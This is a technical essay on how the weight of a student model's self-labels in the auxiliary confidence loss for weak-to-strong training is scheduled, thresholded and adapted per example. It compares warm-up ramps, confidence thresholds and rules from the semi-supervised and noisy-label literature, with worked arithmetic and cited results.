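Lock-in is worst when it affects every example at once. Suppose the threshold is fixed at 0.5 and all the student's predictions are above it, so every self-label is 1. If the weak labels average 0.5, the average target is 0.75 at α = 0.5 and 0.875 at α = 0.75. At α = 0.75, even an example with a weak label of 0 has a target of 0.75, so the student can keep answering "yes" to everything, which gives 50% accuracy on balanced data. At α = 0.5, the target is still above the threshold for every example whose weak label is above 0.

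The balanced threshold removes this trap. Half of the self-labels are 1 and half are 0, so they average 0.5, and if the weak labels do too, the average target is 0.5 at any α. The predictions in the earlier batch, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.90, average 0.69. At α = 0.5, a fixed threshold would pull that average up towards 0.75, while the balanced threshold pulls it down towards 0.5. The released code takes the share of positive self-labels from the weak labels, so the average target is almost the same as in plain training, and the self-labels affect which predictions rise and which fall.

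Experiments on images show how much this kind of safeguard can matter. Arazo and colleagues used one penalty to push each prediction towards certainty and another to keep the average prediction spread evenly over the ten classes. They added the second because networks tend to predict a single class early in training, when most of their predictions are wrong. With 500 labelled images, a weight of 2 on the certainty penalty and 0.1 on the balance penalty gave an error of 83.96%, close to the 90% error of a classifier that gives every image the same label. Raising the balance weight to 2 reduced the error to 23.40%.

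A pretrained student starts from a much better position than an untrained image classifier, which is probably why balancing mattered less in the 2023 experiments.

Balancing controls how many examples get a positive self-label, but not which ones. A student that sorts examples by length can have balanced self-labels and still lock in its mistakes. The number of positives can also be wrong. If 30% of the true answers are "yes" and the threshold gives positive self-labels to half of the batch, at least 20% of the self-labels are wrong, however well the student ranks the examples. Estimating the share of positives from the weak labels helps only to the extent that the supervisor gets that share right. If the weak labels average 40% in that dataset, at least 10% of the self-labels will still be wrong.

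## When the student should begin to trust itself

A schedule raises α at times fixed in advance, so it works only if the student's accuracy follows a roughly predictable course. The usual argument for a warm-up is that the student's predictions are poor at first, so using them as labels would preserve its mistakes. The predictions improve as the student learns the task from the supervisor, but get worse again if training on the weak labels continues long enough for the student to start copying the supervisor's errors. The self-labels should therefore gain weight after the student has learned the task but before it has learned those errors.

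Suppose the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 training items, and that at some point all its disagreements with the student are resolved in favour of the student's answer and nothing changes afterwards.

| When they lock | Disagreements | Student right | Supervisor right | Items correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 250 | 100 | 150 | 650 |
| Midway | 200 | 140 | 60 | 780 |
| Late | 60 | 45 | 15 | 730 |

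Locking in the student's answers early loses 150 correct answers and gains 100. Locking them in late still helps, but less than it could have, because by then the student has learned to give the supervisor's answer almost everywhere and few disagreements are left. The student is right in 75% of those, its highest rate at any of the three points.

The last column is also the number of items the student has right at each moment, since the two models give the same answer everywhere else. On these items, locking every disagreement therefore has the same effect as stopping training at that point, and the best time to do either is when the student's accuracy peaks. Experiments on early stopping are therefore useful evidence about when α should rise. The match isn't exact, because real lock-in is partial and starts with the least certain weak labels, and the student goes on learning afterwards.

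### What the student knows at the first update

The claim that early predictions are poor is true of the released code, where the output layer starts at zero, so every prediction is initially 0.5. Random self-labels would be no better. If the supervisor were right on 700 of 1,000 items, random labels would disagree with it on about 500 and be right on only about 150 of those.

The ties last for a single update, but the self-labels that follow aren't much better. While the output layer is zero, no gradient passes through it to the rest of the model, so the first update changes only that layer, using the weak labels of 32 examples. After that, the predictions differ, and the balanced threshold turns even slight differences into a hard 0 or 1. The self-labels are then as firm as those at the end of training, even though they come from a ranking learned from 32 weak labels. Nothing else in the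 loss discounts these early self-labels, so α has to be low to limit their influence.

Burns and colleagues gave their language-task students a better start by copying the output weights for the tokens "0" and "1". These students begin by comparing how likely each token is to come next. A general preference for "1" does no harm, because the balanced threshold depends only on how the student ranks the examples. But that ranking may still have little to do with the task. If nothing in the text explains that "1" means "correct", the model has little reason to expect "1" more after correct answers than after wrong ones. For the ChatGPT preference data, the team copied the weights of an arbitrary token, so the student's initial preferences between replies were also arbitrary.

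The largest models could already do some of the tasks well without fine-tuning. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues prompted the models instead of fine-tuning them, for example by telling them to respond with 1 if the answer was correct. Accuracy was poor for most model sizes and rose sharply for the biggest. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the biggest models were competitive on many tasks with copies fine-tuned on true labels. The team cautions that many of the language tasks may have appeared in the pretraining data in some form, which probably helps prompting more than fine-tuning. In chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model with no fine-tuning.

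A student that already knows something about the task may still need a warm-up. If it is right on 60% of items and its supervisor on 70%, the supervisor is right in most of their disagreements. A warm-up is worth having when the student's first predictions are less accurate than the weak labels, which is surely true of a student whose output layer starts at zero and probably true of most small models. On an easy task, a very large student with a GPT-2-level supervisor might be more accurate than its supervisor from the start, at least if its first self-labels came from a well-worded prompt. The warm-up would then mostly give the student time to learn the supervisor's mistakes. The published schedule allows for this slightly, because the largest students have a higher final weight and so their α rises one and a half times as fast.

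### Self-labels from before any training

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the limiting case, in which the student's own answers count from the first update and never improve. They wanted to compare the confidence loss with their own method, but they couldn't train GPT-4o-mini with a custom loss because they had no access to its weights. Instead, they gave every training question two answers, one from the weak model and one from the strong model, presumably before it was fine-tuned. This is roughly equivalent to a constant α of 0.5 with self-labels frozen at the start.

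The supervisors were small models instructed to answer like a pirate, and the student was supposed to pick up the style without picking up their factual errors. Somerstep and colleagues' own method, which they call refinement, puts some of the weak answers in a prompt, has the strong model write new answers to the other questions, and fine-tunes on those. GPT-4o then graded the resulting students from 1 to 10 for content and for style. These are the scores on a 100-question version of TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy:

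| Supervisor | Two answers: content | Two answers: style | Refinement: content | Refinement: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.92 | 2.38 | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Gemma 2B | 6.45 | 5.65 | 7.07 | 7.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.18 | 3.57 | 7.07 | 7.85 |
| Falcon 7B | 6.14 | 3.57 | 7.58 | 5.70 |

With two answers per question, the student kept much of its accuracy but learned little of the style. Refinement kept about as much accuracy and taught the student far more of the style. The refined labels also come from the strong model, but that model first gets examples in its prompt of what the supervisor wants. These examples serve as a warm-up and make a large difference to how much of the style the student learns.

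Somerstep and colleagues expected the loss of style from their theory. In a simplified regression model, they consider a student that fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength $\eta$ pulls it back towards its starting point. If $\epsilon_w^2$ is the supervisor's squared bias and $\epsilon_0^2$ the starting model's, the student's expected error is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2\epsilon_w^2+\left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2\epsilon_0^2$$

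plus a cross term that is never negative. At $\eta = 1$, a quarter of each squared bias remains. A stronger pull removes more of the supervisor's bias and keeps more of the student's own. No setting removes both, because the point the student is pulled towards never gets any better. In the confidence loss it can, since each update produces fresh self-labels.

This experiment is a harsh test of early self-trust. It both omitted the warm-up and froze the answers, so we can't tell which change hurt the results. Refinement also drops the weak answers from the training data, which may account for some of its advantage. The persona had to come from the supervisor, since the researchers expected the strong model to score poorly on style without further training. A student that can already tell correct science answers from incorrect ones has much less to learn from its supervisor before its own labels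 become useful.

### How a student can outgrow its labels

The argument also depends on the student improving while it trains on labels that are partly wrong. Burns and colleagues found indirect evidence that it does. They used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal features without changing the model. With true labels, probes on the original pretrained models averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. When the models were first fine-tuned on *weak* labels, probes trained on true labels reached 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to recover from the features. Because the probes used true labels, the 78% measures what the student's features contain, and the student's own answers were noticeably less accurate.

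*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains how this can happen in a setting simple enough for proofs. Each artificial image contains two signals about its class, along with some noise. A signal can be easy or hard, and the supervisor, a linear network, can learn only the easy ones. It correctly labels nearly all images with at least one easy signal and guesses on those with two hard ones. The student, a nonlinear network, can learn both kinds. It learns the hard signals from images that contain one of each, which the supervisor nearly always labels correctly because of the easy signal. The student can then classify the images on which the supervisor guessed.

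There is a proof that, with plenty of data, the student will almost certainly reach an early point in training where it gives the true answer for every training image, including the mislabelled ones. That is an ideal time to reinforce the student's answers where they differ from the labels, because the student is right in every such case.

A pretrained student may need even less supervision. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse a student that learns the easy, task-specific features from its teacher and draws on its pretraining for harder features that the teacher can't capture. On that account, the warm-up only has to last until the student has identified the task, which could take much less time than learning it from scratch.

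### How the supervisor's errors get in

Burns and colleagues tracked the student's accuracy on true test labels during training and found that the pattern depends on the gap between the two models. When the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy typically rose throughout. With larger gaps, it often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. Their detailed curves for this are from the ChatGPT preference data, but they report the same pattern on the language tasks. A long delay before the confidence loss takes effect would do little harm, and would be the safest schedule, if the student never got worse, but with larger gaps the decline may begin before the delay ends.

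"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measured how much the student loses by training to the end by "cheating", using the true test labels to pick the best stopping point. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over the end of training and about 10 points over stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels. Stopping by weak labels therefore recovers only about a third of the loss. On the preference data, true-label stopping gained about 5 points over the end of training. The paper notes that all of these gains may be slightly too high, because the best reading on a noisy curve is partly luck.

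The confidence loss reduced the problem considerably. For large gaps on the language tasks, true-label stopping beat weak-label stopping by about 15 points with plain training but only about 5 with the loss. The 10-point figure covers gaps of all sizes, so it isn't the right comparison. This is the best evidence that self-labels can keep a student near its peak performance. It supports the loss as a whole but doesn't show that a 20% ramp is better than a shorter or longer one.

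Work on noisy labels had already shown this rise and fall. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise arbitrary labels. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) described an early-learning phase followed by memorisation, and used the network's own earlier predictions to hold off memorisation. DivideMix (2020) trains on all the labels unchanged for a few epochs before it starts to separate the probably correct ones from the probably wrong ones.

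Warm-up lengths from the noisy-label literature don't carry over to weak-to-strong training. A network has to see a randomly wrong label several times to memorise it, so a warm-up of several epochs can be safe when errors are random. A weak supervisor's errors follow patterns, which the student can learn from examples it sees only once, so accuracy can fall within the first epoch.

Oh and colleagues suggest a mechanism for the decline, though they observe the decline only in experiments and leave the proof open. The mechanism depends on the slope of cross-entropy, which is the prediction minus the target. If a supervisor gives hard labels that are right 85% of the time and the student's predictions are all near 0.5, each label has about the same effect on the update, so the correct majority determines its direction. If the student later puts 95% on the true answer everywhere, the size of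 the slope is only 0.05 for a correct label but 0.95 for a wrong one. The wrong labels, though fewer, then have more than three times the combined effect of the correct ones. If the mislabelled examples share a feature, as images with two hard signals do, the student can start to unlearn what it knew about that feature.

By the same arithmetic, if the self-labels are correct, an α of 0.5 at this stage moves the target for a mislabelled example from 0 to 0.5 and reduces its pull from 0.95 to 0.45. The total pull of the wrong labels is then still about 1.6 times that of the correct ones. At an α of 0.75, the pull of a mislabelled example falls to 0.20, and the correct labels again have the stronger total pull. So the self-labels help most once the student has become confident in the right answers, but they need to be in place before the wrong labels have had much time to affect it.

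### One window for every example?

A single α applies to all the examples in a batch, but the student may be ready to trust itself on some before others. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how much harm this can do. Their student and teacher are networks with a fixed random first layer and a trainable output layer. The teacher has a limited number of neurons, while the student has infinitely many. The student starts from zero and trains only on the teacher's predictions.

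In this setting one can split the teacher's predictions into components that the student learns independently. By time $t$ it has learned a fraction

$$1-e^{-\psi t}$$

of a component with learning speed $\psi$. Take one component with a speed of 1 and another with a speed of 0.01. At $t=5$ the student has learned 99% of the fast one and 5% of the slow one, while at $t=500$ it has learned practically all of both. If the fast component is the real task and the slow one is mostly teacher error, the student should stop near $t=5$. Without early stopping it ends up reproducing the teacher.

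With good timing, the student's error can be as low as about the square of the teacher's, on a scale where predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1. A teacher error of 0.01 then allows a student error on the order of 0.0001. But this assumes the student learns all parts of the task at the same speed. Oliveira and Paquette also construct a task with a large part that the student learns quickly and a small part that it learns slowly, where each part on its own would allow the full improvement. By the time the student has learned the small part, it has started copying the teacher's errors on the large one. Even with the best stopping time, the student's error scales as the teacher's to the power 5/3 instead of 2, which is still a big improvement.

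If the teacher can't represent some part of the task, no stopping time gives more than a constant-factor improvement. The model differs most from a real student here, because a real student can draw on its pretraining. The results also rest on an assumption about random features that the paper supports with simulations but doesn't prove, and they don't cover the confidence loss. Still, the timing conflict should matter for α too. A student may be ready to overrule its supervisor on short factual questions while it is still learning what counts as a correct answer to long ones.

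The amount of data also matters. Oh and colleagues trained students on 75, 2,000 and 20,000 artificial images, using labels from a supervisor with 85.1% test accuracy. With 20,000 images, the student became almost perfect early on and then lost its advantage. With 2,000, it finished above its supervisor without early stopping, so students don't always lose their advantage as training continues. With 75, the student never got far above its supervisor. In their version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the student's gain over its supervisor after a fixed 300 epochs was 2.4 points with 1,000 examples and 0.7 with 2,500. These results varied a lot between runs, and no one fine-tunes a language model for 300 epochs, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. They do suggest that good timing matters more when weak labels are plentiful, as they usually are, since a model can produce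 them easily.

### Why a share of training is a poor clock

Even if a window exists, "the first 20% of training" is an odd way to locate it. A student learns from updates, and some updates move it further than others. The cosine learning rate in the code that Burns and colleagues released is proportional to $1+\cos(\pi s)$ at fraction $s$ of training, so the share of the total learning rate used so far is

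$$s+\frac{\sin(\pi s)}{\pi}$$

This gives the earlier figures of 20% and 39% of the summed learning rate for the first 10% and 20% of updates. By the halfway point, the share is about 82%. The code also accepts a constant learning rate, under which the first 10% of steps account for exactly 10% of the total. Switching to it halves the share of learning that takes place before α jumps at 10%, even though the loss is unchanged. The summed learning rate is only a rough measure of how much the student has learned, because successive updates can cancel out, but it is a better measure than the number of steps.

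The number of epochs changes the meaning of the fraction too. This table shows when a 20% ramp ends with batches of 32:

| Training run | Updates | Ramp ends after about | Share of the dataset seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 examples, 2 epochs | 31 | 6 updates, 200 examples | 40% |
| 10,000 examples, 1 epoch | 312 | 62 updates, 2,000 examples | 20% |
| 10,000 examples, 2 epochs | 625 | 125 updates, 4,000 examples | 40% |
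| 10,000 examples, 5 epochs | 1,562 | 312 updates, 10,000 examples | 100% |

With two epochs, as in the 2023 language experiments, the ramp ends before the student has seen every example once. That may be right, since accuracy can start to fall within the first epoch. But a student that needs 2,000 examples to learn the task would get there halfway up the ramp in the third run, while in the first run α would reach its maximum after only 200 examples. Copying "20%" from a paper into a run with a different dataset, number of epochs or learning-rate schedule changes the point in the student's learning at which α rises.

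## The shape of the rise, and rules that replace the clock

The shape of α's rise matters mainly because it determines when α passes the critical weight for each disagreement, above which the student's own answer can persist despite the weak label. Two curves that pass those weights at the same updates have nearly the same effect, even if they look different on a plot. The fraction of training completed may be a poor guide to what the student knows, and some methods ignore it, instead setting the weight from the student's confidence on each example.

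### Four shapes compared

Let $u$ be the fraction of the ramp completed, so that $g(u)$ is the share of the final weight that α has reached. The four ramps below all start when training does, end 20% of the way through it and have a final weight of 0.5. The last three columns give the earliest point in training at which the student can sustain an answer that the weak label gives probability $q$.

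| Shape | $g(u)$ | $q=0.4$ | $q=0.2$ | $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at the end | 0 until $u=1$, then 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Straight line | $u$ | 6.7% | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| Gaussian | $e^{-5(1-u)^2}$ | 10.6% | 15.2% | 16.9% |
| Staircase with five stairs | $\lfloor 5u\rfloor/5$ | 8.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% |

The Gaussian ramp starts at 0.007 instead of zero, rises slowly at first, and is steepest in its second half. Compared with a linear ramp, it protects the most uncertain weak labels for another 4% of training, which is about 25 updates or 800 examples in the 625-update run. Protection for a label of 0.2 ends about one update apart under the two ramps, while for a label of 0.1 it ends sooner under the Gaussian.

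A straight line that starts rising at 6.8% of training and reaches 0.5 at 18.2% passes all three critical weights within 0.2 percentage points of the Gaussian. So for this loss, a Gaussian ramp is roughly a short delay followed by a faster linear rise. The choice between a linear and a Gaussian ramp matters more when the critical weight is a small fraction of the final weight. With a final weight of 0.75, a linear ramp with no delay reaches the critical weight for a label of 0.2 at 10.0% of training, and the Gaussian reaches it at 12.6%.

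The step differs most from the other shapes. Like the near-step in OpenAI's released code, it raises α too abruptly for the student to override uncertain labels before confident ones. A staircase roughly preserves that order. It also holds α constant on each stair, so an experimenter can see how the student behaves at one weight before raising it.

### Ramps in semi-supervised learning

These shapes come from semi-supervised image classification, where the rising weight applies to a loss on unlabelled images and a separate loss on true labels keeps its full weight.

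In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained networks on their own hard predictions for unlabelled images. The weight on that loss stayed at zero until $t=100$, rose linearly to 3 at $t=600$ and stayed there, so the delay took up a sixth of the warm-up. Lee was concerned that too much weight would disturb learning from the labelled images and too little would waste the unlabelled ones. The final weights of 3 on this loss and 1 on the labelled loss can't be converted to an α of 0.75, because α balances two losses on the same example and these losses apply to different images.

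The Gaussian curve comes from *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016). Laine and Aila's networks made two predictions for each image under different random distortions, and a penalty pushed the two to agree. The weight on the penalty rose over the first 80 of 300 epochs, or 27% of training. They call a slow rise "very important" because otherwise the network easily gets stuck in a solution that doesn't classify the images meaningfully. But they give no figures for faster ramps, and they raised the learning rate along the same curve. Halfway through the ramp, both were at 29% of their maximum, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the benefit came from the low weight and how much from the small steps.

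In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola used the same formula, which they call "sigmoid-shaped". They fixed the ramp at 40,000 steps for their convolutional networks. Their runs on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, lasted from 180,000 to 600,000 steps, so the ramp took up between 7% and 22% of training. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the ramp lasted 5 epochs out of 180 or 300. In *MixMatch*, Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019)used a straight line instead, over the first 16,000 steps. They justified ramping up as "common practice" and cited Tarvainen and Valpola, whose ramp had a different shape and length.

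Few people tested the ramp itself. Tarvainen and Valpola tested it indirectly by giving the network two outputs, one trained on the true labels and the other trained to agree with the self-generated targets. A penalty kept the two outputs close together. The ramp seemed to become redundant when the penalty was moderate, but the network did badly when the penalty was too weak. This suggests that a ramp helps partly by keeping bad early targets away from the output used for predictions.

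*A New Semi-supervised Learning Benchmark for Classifying View and Diagnosing Aortic Stenosis* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2021) provides a more direct test, applying MixMatch to ultrasound images of the heart. Average balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, was 62.66% with a constant weight, 63.28% with a ramp from the start and 63.86% with a ramp after a delay. The order matches the argument for a warm-up, but the highest and lowest averages differ by only 1.2 points. Huang and colleagues credit much of MixMatch's success to mixup.

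The evidence for ramps in this field is an unquantified report of collapse and a measured gain of about one point. Both can be true if a ramp matters a great deal when training is unstable and very little otherwise.

### A confidence threshold instead of a ramp

French, Mackiewicz and Fisher (2017), in *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*, replaced the Gaussian ramp with a rule based on confidence. They had true labels for one kind of image, such as computer-generated digits, and wanted a classifier for another kind, such as photographed digits. Their targets were predictions from a copy of the network whose weights were a running average of the network's own. If the probability of the most likely class was below 0.968, they dropped that image's target for the update.

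The change greatly improved accuracy on three of the eight tasks, averaged over five runs. Accuracy rose from 15.9% to 96.5% going from computer-generated digits to photographed ones, from 18.3% to 74.2% going from one set of object photographs to another, and from 14.0% to 34.2% going from handwritten digits to photographed ones. On the other five tasks it changed by less than one percentage point, usually downwards. These results fit the idea that how self-generated targets are held back matters most where training would otherwise collapse.

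Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) made the general case against ramps in *FixMatch*. Their method makes a prediction on a lightly altered image and, if its confidence is at least 0.95, uses it as a hard label for a heavily altered copy of the same image. They kept the weight on this loss constant because they found no need to raise it during training. They suggested that this is because few predictions pass the threshold early on, so the self-labels have little influence until the network becomes more confident. If 5% of images pass at first and 80% pass later, the average weight per image rises sixteenfold without a schedule. FixMatch did very well on the standard benchmarks, but it changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of using a threshold instead of a ramp.

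Later work kept the idea but changed the threshold. FlexMatch (2021) lowers it for classes where the network makes few confident predictions. FreeMatch (2022) starts it low and raises it along with the network's average confidence. Both address the complaint that a high fixed threshold wastes too much unlabelled data early in training, so they let in more self-labels at a stage when a ramp would keep them out.

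FixMatch's argument has a problem in weak-to-strong training, because the weak label still contributes to the target when the student is confident. Suppose the student predicts 0.97 for "yes", the weak label is 0.2, and α is 0.75 when the student's confidence is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The target is then 0.8, so training lowers the prediction. Once the prediction drops below 0.95, the target becomes 0.2, and the student ends up agreeing with the supervisor.

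For a threshold $\tau$ to sustain the disagreement, the mixed target must itself be above the threshold, which requires

$$\alpha>\frac{\tau-q}{1-q}$$

With $\tau=0.95$ and $q=0.2$, α has to be above 0.94 for the student's prediction to stay above the threshold. With the same $q$, the threshold has to be below 0.8 if α is 0.75, and below 0.6 if α is 0.5. These figures come from the same one-example model as before, and in a real student, training on related examples might hold the prediction up. Still, a confidence loss that copies 0.95 from FixMatch may override the supervisor much less often than expected.

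### Weights for each example

A threshold is the crudest way to treat examples differently. Several methods give each one its own weight.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, use the loss on each example as a clue to whether its label is wrong. Correctly labelled images tend to reach a low loss sooner. They fit two overlapping distributions to the losses, one for probably correct labels and one for probably wrong ones, and set

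$$\alpha_i=P(\text{label } i \text{ is wrong}\mid \text{loss}_i)$$

In the method of Arazo and colleagues, an example with a 90% chance of having a wrong label takes 90% of its target from the network's own prediction. The DivideMix paper compares this method with the fixed-weight bootstrapping of Reed and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomised. Test accuracy at the end of training was 58.4% with the fixed weight and 91.9% with the method of Arazo and colleagues. Their full method also uses mixup, so the gap can't be attributed to the weights alone.

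The approach still needs a warm-up, because the losses don't separate until the network has learned something. It also depends on the wrong labels being hard to learn. Once a student learns the pattern in its supervisor's mistakes, the mistaken labels have low losses too. Two epochs of training leave very little time to measure the losses and act on them.

*ProSelfLC* (2021) combines the clock with confidence. With $s$ as the fraction of training completed and $H(p)$ as the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, the weight is

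$$\alpha(s,p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-B(s-0.5)}}\left(1-\frac{H(p)}{H_{\max}}\right)$$

The left-hand factor is a logistic curve that reaches one half at the midpoint of training, and $B$ sets its steepness. With $B=10$, this factor is only about 0.05 when the published weak-to-strong ramp ends. The right-hand factor is 0 for a prediction spread evenly over the answers and 1 for a prediction that puts all its probability on one answer. In the reported experiments, this rule gave higher accuracy than fixed mixtures on image datasets with noisy labels. However, its target uses the network's soft prediction, which can't counteract a weak label, so using the rule in weak-to-strong training would probably require a hard self-label as well.

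The closest test to the 2023 setup is by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*. They started from the auxiliary confidence loss and replaced α with

$$\beta(x)=\frac{e^{\text{CE}(f,\hat f)}}{e^{\text{CE}(f,\hat f)}+e^{\text{CE}(f,\hat f_w)}}$$

where $f$ is the student's prediction, $\hat f$ is its self-label and $\hat f_w$ is the supervisor's answer as a hard label. They describe this as giving the student's own answer more weight when the student is confident.

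The printed formula does the reverse. If the two models agree, the two cross-entropies are equal and β is exactly 0.5. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question and the student gives its own answer probability $p$, the exponentials become $1/p$ and $1/(1-p)$, and the formula simplifies to

$$\beta=1-p$$

A student that is 90% sure the supervisor is wrong thus gets a weight of only 0.1, and no student gets more than 0.5. Minus signs in the exponents would give $\beta=p$, which matches the description, so the formula may contain a misprint. It isn't clear which version produced the results.

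The adaptive weight gave a small gain over the fixed one. Guo and colleagues trained five pairs of models on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, using only the supervisor's labels. The adaptive weight beat the fixed one by 0.19 to 0.42 points, with an average of 0.27. The fixed-weight loss had beaten plain training on the supervisor's predictions by an average of 0.47 points. With a pretrained student, the adaptive weight raised accuracy from 82.38% to 82.51% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and from 71.73% to 71.99% on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. In one test with deliberately corrupted CIFAR-10 labels, the fixed weight left the student at 92.60%, about a point below the same model trained from scratch, and the adaptive weight raised it to 93.69%.

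Guo and colleagues also varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the fixed-weight loss was more sensitive to α than their own loss was to temperatures between 0.1 and 8. That is a practical advantage, although the two settings do different things and their ranges aren't directly comparable. They treat α as a constant to tune by hand, so they compare an adaptive weight with a constant one. A well-chosen ramp might close a gap of a quarter of a point.

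The possible misprint affects another of their findings. During training, a growing share of examples had a β of exactly 0.5, which they took as a sign that the student was improving and increasingly agreeing with the supervisor's correct answers. Under the printed formula, a β of 0.5 only means that the two models agree, possibly on a wrong answer.

### An adaptive weight for judging video quality

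Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, combined an adaptive weight with a ramp. Their student is a large multimodal model that learns to say which of two videos looks better, mostly from the scores of five existing quality models. The supplement gives the weight on the confidence term as

$$\lambda=\frac{e^{L_{\text{conf}}/T}}{e^{L_{\text{conf}}/T}+e^{L_{\text{CE}}/T}}\times\min\left(1,\frac{s}{0.1}\right)$$

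The right-hand factor is a linear ramp over the first 10% of training, and it includes the division that OpenAI's code leaves out. The temperature $T$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over the same period, which makes the weight more sensitive to differences between the two losses. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss on the weak labels, and $L_{\text{conf}}$ is the entropy of the student's predictions. Cao and colleagues call this an auxiliary confidence loss, but it is a penalty on uncertainty and has no self-label. Burns and colleagues found that this kind of term generally did less well than the hard mixed target.

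Like the formula in *Vision Superalignment*, this one puts little weight on the student's own confidence when the student confidently disagrees with the weak label. This conflicts with the stated aim, which was for the student to reinforce its confident predictions particularly where they differ from the weak labels. Suppose the video comparison is a single choice between two answers. A student that puts 90% on the answer the supervisor rejects has low entropy and a high loss on the weak label, so the weight on its own confidence is practically zero. If it puts 90% on the supervisor's answer, the weight is 0.9.

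The table compares the rules for a student that disagrees with a hard weak label on a yes-or-no question. It applies the formulas as printed to a point late in training, when any time factor is close to 1.

| Rule | Student 60% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published schedule, final weight 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Threshold of 0.95, weight 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| ProSelfLC | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
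| Guo and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Cao and colleagues (weight on entropy) | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People call all the rules below the top row confidence-based, yet they disagree about whether a confident dissenter deserves more weight or less.

The more intuitive rule, in which the weight grows with confidence, has a drawback. A weak label that lowers the student's confidence also lowers the weight, so the label pulls harder. With a hard self-label and ProSelfLC's confidence factor, the mixed target in the one-example model is below the student's prediction at every level of confidence, so the student can't disagree with the weak label indefinitely. The disagreement can still outlast training, because a very confident prediction moves slowly and most training runs are short.

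The feedback is reversed in the formula that Guo and colleagues printed. If the weak label is 0.2 and the student starts at 0.7, the weight on the confidence loss rises as the student's prediction falls. The prediction settles at 0.556, just above the 0.5 needed to keep its answer.

Cao and colleagues added their confidence loss to an existing training recipe and measured the correlation between the student's ranking of videos and human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The loss made almost no difference on familiar kinds of video. On unfamiliar kinds, it raised the correlation from 0.641 to 0.663 for one student and from 0.628 to 0.648 for another. They didn't test the same loss with a fixed weight, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from varying the weight.

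### Students that are confident and wrong

All of these rules rely on confidence being related to correctness, but a student that is sure of a wrong answer passes any test of confidence. French and colleagues ran into this when they trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers. Even with their confidence threshold in place, the error rate fell and then rose to high values as the network came to label most images "1", the most common digit in the new dataset. Raising α slowly would not necessarily have prevented this. A penalty for unbalanced predictions, which serves a similar purpose to the balanced threshold, did help.

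One reply is to calibrate the student, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. Chuan Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern image classifiers were often overconfident and that dividing their logits by a single number, chosen on held-out labelled examples, largely fixed this. For a yes-or-no question, this division leaves the ranking within a batch unchanged and never moves a prediction across 0.5, so it can't correct a wrong self-label. The most it can do is reduce the number of wrong self-labels that pass a threshold, or the weight they receive.

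Weak-to-strong training also lacks the true labels for choosing that number, and weak labels are a poor substitute. Suppose a student is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, which is perfect calibration. If its supervisor is right 70% of the time with independent errors, the two agree on

$$0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$$

of the questions. Calibrating against the weak labels would cut the student's confidence to 66%, penalising it for being right where the supervisor is wrong.

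The other response is to use a second model. In *Co-teaching* (2018), two networks train together, and each selects the examples whose labels the other should train on. DivideMix uses a similar exchange. If two students are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions and are wrong on 6% of those, but if they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question and are still wrong on 20%.

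Two copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same weak labels, are probably closer to the second case. The running average that French and colleagues used is not an independent check at all, because it averages the student's own earlier weights. A second student from a different model family would be better, but training it would roughly double the compute. The supervisor is also a second model, but its answers are the ones in dispute.

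### Differences for a pretrained student

The dramatic gains in semi-supervised learning came from preventing collapse, mostly in networks that started with random weights. A pretrained student with a balanced threshold is less likely to collapse, so it has less to gain from a careful ramp or a confidence test. The one-point difference that Huang and colleagues measured is probably a better guide to what changing the ramp's shape could achieve than the eighty points that French and colleagues gained on photographed digits. This is still a guess, because no semi-supervised experiment takes all its labels from a weak supervisor with systematic errors.

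True labels also make mistakes in the schedule less harmful. In MixMatch, a weight that rises too early adds bad targets for unlabelled images, but the labelled images keep correcting the network at full strength. In the confidence loss, a higher α reduces the weight on the weak labels, which are the only outside source of correction. This is a reason to raise α more cautiously early in training than the semi-supervised results suggest, though a long warm-up has its own drawback.

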